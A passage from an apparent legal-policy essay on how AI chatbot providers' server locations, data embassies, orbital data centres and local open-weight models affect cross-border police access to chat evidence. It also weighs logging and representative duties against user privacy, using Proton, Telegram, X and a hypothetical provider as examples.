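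When Proton launched its chatbot, Lumo, it announced that it was moving most of its physical infrastructure out of Switzerland because of the proposals, starting with Lumo. According to Heise's *Surveillance*, chief executive Andy Yen said the company chose Germany for Lumo's servers for the same reason. Proton was also setting up sites in Norway but did not intend to leave Switzerland altogether.

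The timing and Yen's explanation make it credible that Proton wanted to avoid the new duties, but it also had commercial reasons to move. The same announcement presented the move as an investment of more than 100 million euros in the EU and a contribution to "EuroStack", a campaign for European alternatives to American technology. A European address also helps Proton market its privacy services to Europeans.

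Moving the servers would not by itself free Proton from the Swiss rules. Altorfer, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *Regulierungsfolgenabschätzung*, an economic study of the reform, explain that the extra duties would apply only to companies based in Switzerland, and Proton is still based there. The rules may also have posed less of a threat to Lumo than to Proton's email service, because they cover services that let users communicate with each other, although they also extend to online storage. The move does put the machines out of reach of Swiss police, but within reach of German police. It also makes it easier for Proton to leave Switzerland later and makes a threat to leave more convincing. Samuel Bendahan, a Socialist member of the Swiss parliament, shared some of Proton's concerns about the state but told the broadcaster RTS that in a democracy companies should argue rather than threaten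 to leave, according to Le News' *Proton freezes Swiss investment over surveillance fears* (2025).

Lumo's design protects chats more than its location does. Proton says it keeps no logs of conversations on its servers and encrypts saved chats so that only the user's devices can open them. An order served in either country would therefore probably produce account details at most. The servers still have to read each request to answer it, and a court might be able to order a company to start recording. In 2021, France sought the internet address of a climate activist who used Proton's email service. Because Proton is based in Switzerland, France had to go through the Swiss authorities, who made Proton log the address. France obtained the address, but the contents of the messages remained encrypted.

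Proton moved its chatbot to escape rules that Switzerland has not finalized and may never adopt in their original form. Bodoky (2026) reported in February, in *VÜPF revision*, that after heavy criticism the government had ordered an external impact assessment and begun preparing a second consultation. The debate was still going in September, according to Zhang (2026) in *Switzerland juggles fighting crime against threat to tech-privacy industry*.

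### Choosing a European state to receive orders

Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Directive*, a law firm briefing from February 2026, advises companies to determine the "optimal Member State" for receiving orders under the EU's e-Evidence rules. Companies can also hire a representative, and Prighter's *EU e-Evidence* offers a choice of offices in several EU countries.

Bird & Bird do not define "optimal", and it does not necessarily mean "lenient". When they wrote, only Croatia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had adopted the necessary laws, so a company choosing almost any other state could not know its procedures or penalties. National laws may set fines above the EU figure of 2% of worldwide turnover. A company might sensibly prefer a country for its language or because it already has staff there. It could instead look for low fines or an authority inclined to object to other states' orders,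 but there is no public evidence that an AI company has done so.

Companies with no office in the EU have the widest choice, because those already established there must designate one of their establishments. An American company with its European headquarters in Dublin would naturally choose Ireland, though it probably located there more because of tax than because of rules on evidence.

Naming a representative also exposes the company to orders from the state it chooses. According to a European Parliament summary, the directive covers orders under a member state's own law to a representative on its territory, as well as orders from abroad. If the California provider appoints someone in Dublin, Irish police can send their own demands to that person. Choosing Dublin doesn't protect an office elsewhere, either. A negotiating text from the Council of the European Union (2022) preserved national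 authorities' power to directly approach companies established on their territory, so German police could still go to a German office.

### Saudi Arabia's data embassies

A state can also attract data centres by promising not to apply its own law to them. On 14 April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law. The draft would let private data centres in the country, which it calls "data embassies", host a foreign entity's data and services under foreign law. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the draft as creating three kinds of AI hub. A foreign government would run the most protected kind by itself, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025).

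The model comes from a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* identifies it as the first of its kind. Estonia stored copies of its own government records in a data centre in Luxembourg so that the state could keep running if the country was attacked. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the data centre without permission. A hub that hosts a commercial chatbot would extend the same protection to private companies and their users.

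Saudi Arabia's motives seem to be mainly economic. DGA Group says the aim is to attract foreign governments and companies to build AI infrastructure. Computer Weekly also reported that analysts thought embassy status could help the country get advanced American chips, whose export the United States had restricted. An American company might also hope to reassure customers who distrust Saudi courts and police, which would give it a reason to avoid Saudi orders in particular.

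The draft has not become law, as far as public sources show. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* still listed it as not enacted in May 2026. In July, DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) named new Saudi policies and consultations but did not include the draft.

Even if Saudi Arabia enacts the proposal, a data embassy would protect data mainly from the host country. If the California provider moved its chats from Ireland to a Saudi hub under American law, Saudi police would have to stay out of the hub, but an American warrant would work as before, and Canada and France could still send the company their own orders. A hub might help a company more if it were governed by the law of a country with a strict blocking law, provided that nobody outside the hub could open the data.

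### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to run AI on satellites, which would put the computers outside every state's territory because Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming any part of space. But the International Bar Association's *In orbit* explains that Article VIII gives jurisdiction and control over a space object to the state that registered it. A similar rule for ships allowed Turkey, in the Lotus case, to treat a death aboard a Turkish vessel as if it had happened in Turkey.

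If the Norwegian computers had been on an American-registered satellite, the United States would have had a better argument that part of the deepfake was made within its jurisdiction. Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* proposes to make this explicit by treating US-licensed satellites as American soil for data privacy and export control. The US communications regulator took a narrower view in 2025, suggesting that space operations need no environmental review because they take place entirely outside US jurisdiction, according to Morgan Lewis' *For Orbital Data Centers, NEPA Could Be the Next Frontier* (2026). The regulator's proposal concerned one environmental statute, so it would hardly stop a prosecutor from relying on Article VIII.

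JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) calls jurisdiction over data in orbit a "mirage", because several states may have claims to it. But overlapping claims are not new, since six states already have some link with the deepfake. Orbit also changes little about access to evidence. Police cannot board a satellite, but they could seldom get much from a seized inference server anyway. The operator controls the satellite from the ground and retrieves data through ground stations, so a court with power over the operator can order it to produce that data.

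A company could try to register its satellites in a permissive country, much as shipowners use flags of convenience. However, only a state that launched a satellite, arranged its launch or provided the launch site can register it. The registering state must also authorise and supervise private operators if it is responsible for them under the Outer Space Treaty. A California company would still be subject to California courts wherever it registered its satellites.

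The Space Review attributes the interest in orbital data centres mainly to shortages of resources for data centres in the United States, and avoiding court orders does not appear to be the motive for current projects. Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth* quotes a forecast by Starcloud, an American start-up, that energy in space will cost a tenth as much as on land. Starcloud put a satellite with one Nvidia AI chip into orbit in November 2025, and two months later SpaceX applied to launch up to a million satellites for orbital computing. No full-scale commercial data centre was operating in space in 2026, according to D Young & Co's *Data in space*.

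### Models on the user's own computer

A far more practical way to leave no records with a provider is to run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on one's own computer. If the user in Toronto had run such an image model at home, no request would have gone to Norway, and nothing would have been stored in Ireland, Germany or Virginia. Typing and inference would both have taken place in Canada, so there would be no argument about where the picture was made.

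The evidence would be in Canada too. Canadian police could search the computer for the weights, the picture and any history the program had saved. Popular image programs write the prompt, the model's name and the seed into the picture file, whereas a hosted chatbot may never show its user the seed. With the details in the file and the right software, an expert might be able to recreate the image almost exactly.

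The danger for investigators is that everything could be on one encrypted disk. If the user wipes it, no backup remains. No company will have flagged the request or kept the account details, so police would have to identify the user another way. If the user posted the picture online, the social network might have the login address. A site that distributes models might have a record of the download, though downloading a general-purpose model proves very little.

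Hosted services are moving part of the way towards this. On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its AI through WhatsApp without Meta being able to read the conversation. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* describes it as the biggest structural change in consumer chatbot privacy in two years. Meta still runs the service and can receive an order, but an order from any state should yield no readable chats.

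### What a company cannot easily move

A company can put its servers out of a state's reach more easily than its people. Telegram had scattered its data centres and divided its keys, but French authorities still arrested Pavel Durov in August 2024. A month later the company changed its terms to let it disclose the internet addresses and phone numbers of criminal suspects in response to valid legal requests from authorities. Before then it had promised such disclosures only for terrorism suspects. The timing suggests that the arrest contributed to the change, though this is hard to prove.

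Property and customers give a state similar power. In August 2024, X closed its office in Brazil during a dispute over orders to block accounts, leaving no representative there. A Supreme Court judge blocked the whole network in Brazil and froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet service that Elon Musk controls through SpaceX. X named a representative, paid about 5 million dollars in fines and returned in October. A smaller country with fewer users might have had much less success.

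A company also cannot avoid France's Article 113-2-1, an American warrant or a European production order by moving a server. It can put data beyond such orders only by giving up control of the data or not keeping it. Giving up control has commercial drawbacks, because the company could not then recover a customer's lost chats, use chats for training or easily investigate abuse.

These limits have the least effect on a company with no office, staff or significant revenue in the investigating state. France can punish X in Paris, but it could do little to a small image service whose owners stay in a country that refuses to cooperate. France could block the site, which would reduce its French audience but would not give investigators any logs.

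### Remedies and their cost to privacy

Lawmakers could respond to short retention periods by requiring companies to keep logs. The EU's AI Act already requires this for high-risk systems, but a rule for every chatbot would be much more intrusive, because companies would have to store the private conversations of millions of people in case a few became evidence. Altorfer and colleagues warn that even compulsory metadata storage makes a service a more attractive target for hackers and increases the harm from each breach. The EU's highest court has ruled out general retention of communications data for fighting ordinary crime.

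Logging duties also cost money. Companies that Altorfer and colleagues interviewed expected to spend about 1 million Swiss francs a year under the lighter Swiss duties. For the full duties, they estimated 2 to 3 million francs at the start and 1.5 million a year afterwards. These figures may be too high, because the study was commissioned by FONGIT, a Geneva organisation that supports start-ups, and Proton was among those interviewed. The study's forecast of the total economic loss by 2035, between 3 billion and 36 billion francs, is too wide to be much use. Its argument that criminals would switch to foreign services is more persuasive, especially as people can also avoid logging by running AI models on home computers.

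A narrower rule would require companies to answer preservation orders quickly and keep a short routing record without the contents of chats. Police would lose some cases because the evidence had vanished before anyone complained. Losing those cases seems better than storing everyone's conversations, especially since many victims of online abuse discover it through a copy that someone else has posted.

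A duty to name a local representative intrudes less on users' privacy, provided that courts control what the representative must hand over. The EU adopted a common system partly because its members had been claiming jurisdiction on different grounds. A document on EU Monitor lists states that relied on a company's seat, the market it served or the location of its data. But governments can also threaten a local representative. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app from their stores after officials reportedly threatened to prosecute their local staff. A worldwide duty to keep staff in every market would let repressive states put the same pressure on chatbot companies.

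Common rules on competing claims to jurisdiction would help more with trials than with evidence. The Budapest Convention only asks states to consult each other where appropriate. From February 2027, an EU regulation will set out how one member state can transfer a criminal case to another, but it will not bind Canada or the United States. A wider agreement could give priority to the state where the user acted or the victim lives, and little weight to where inference took place. It could also threaten privacy, because states might exchange more files on suspects or send a case to whichever country has the broadest powers to collect data. Shurson's requirement of a link with both the crime and the provider would reduce that risk if it applied to every order for evidence.

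### Moving the invented company's storage out of Ireland

Suppose the provider moved its main database from Ireland to Switzerland before the user made the picture, but kept the backup in Germany, the flag in Virginia and the legal representative in Dublin. Ten days after the request, the user has posted the picture and deleted the chat, but the cleanup program has not yet erased it.

Irish police could no longer enter the building that holds the chat, and France might have to ask Switzerland rather than Ireland for a physical search. American prosecutors could still serve their warrant in California, and a French judge could still send a European order to Dublin. The provider might object that Swiss law forbids collecting evidence in Switzerland for a foreign state without permission. That objection would be fairly weak if the provider's engineers could open the chat from California. Canada's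 position would not change, and the user could still face trial in the same countries.

Other destinations would give different results:

| New home for the main database | Main change |
|---|---|
| United States | The provider could no longer use storage in Ireland to argue that European privacy law stands in the way of an American warrant |
| Germany | French prosecutors could request the main copy under a European Investigation Order, which Ireland does not accept |
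| China | A strict blocking law would apply, so the provider might have to break Chinese law to obey an American warrant |

A move from Ireland to Germany or the United States could therefore make the chat easier to obtain. Only the move to China would create a serious new obstacle, and investigators could avoid it by obtaining the German backup while that copy still existed.

The provider could protect the chat far more effectively without leaving Ireland. It could store the key to saved chats only on the user's device, so that neither the company nor anyone who ordered it to produce the Irish and German copies could read them. Or it could erase deleted chats within a day and keep no backups. The French preservation order would then arrive a week too late, and only the safety flag in Virginia would be left to preserve.
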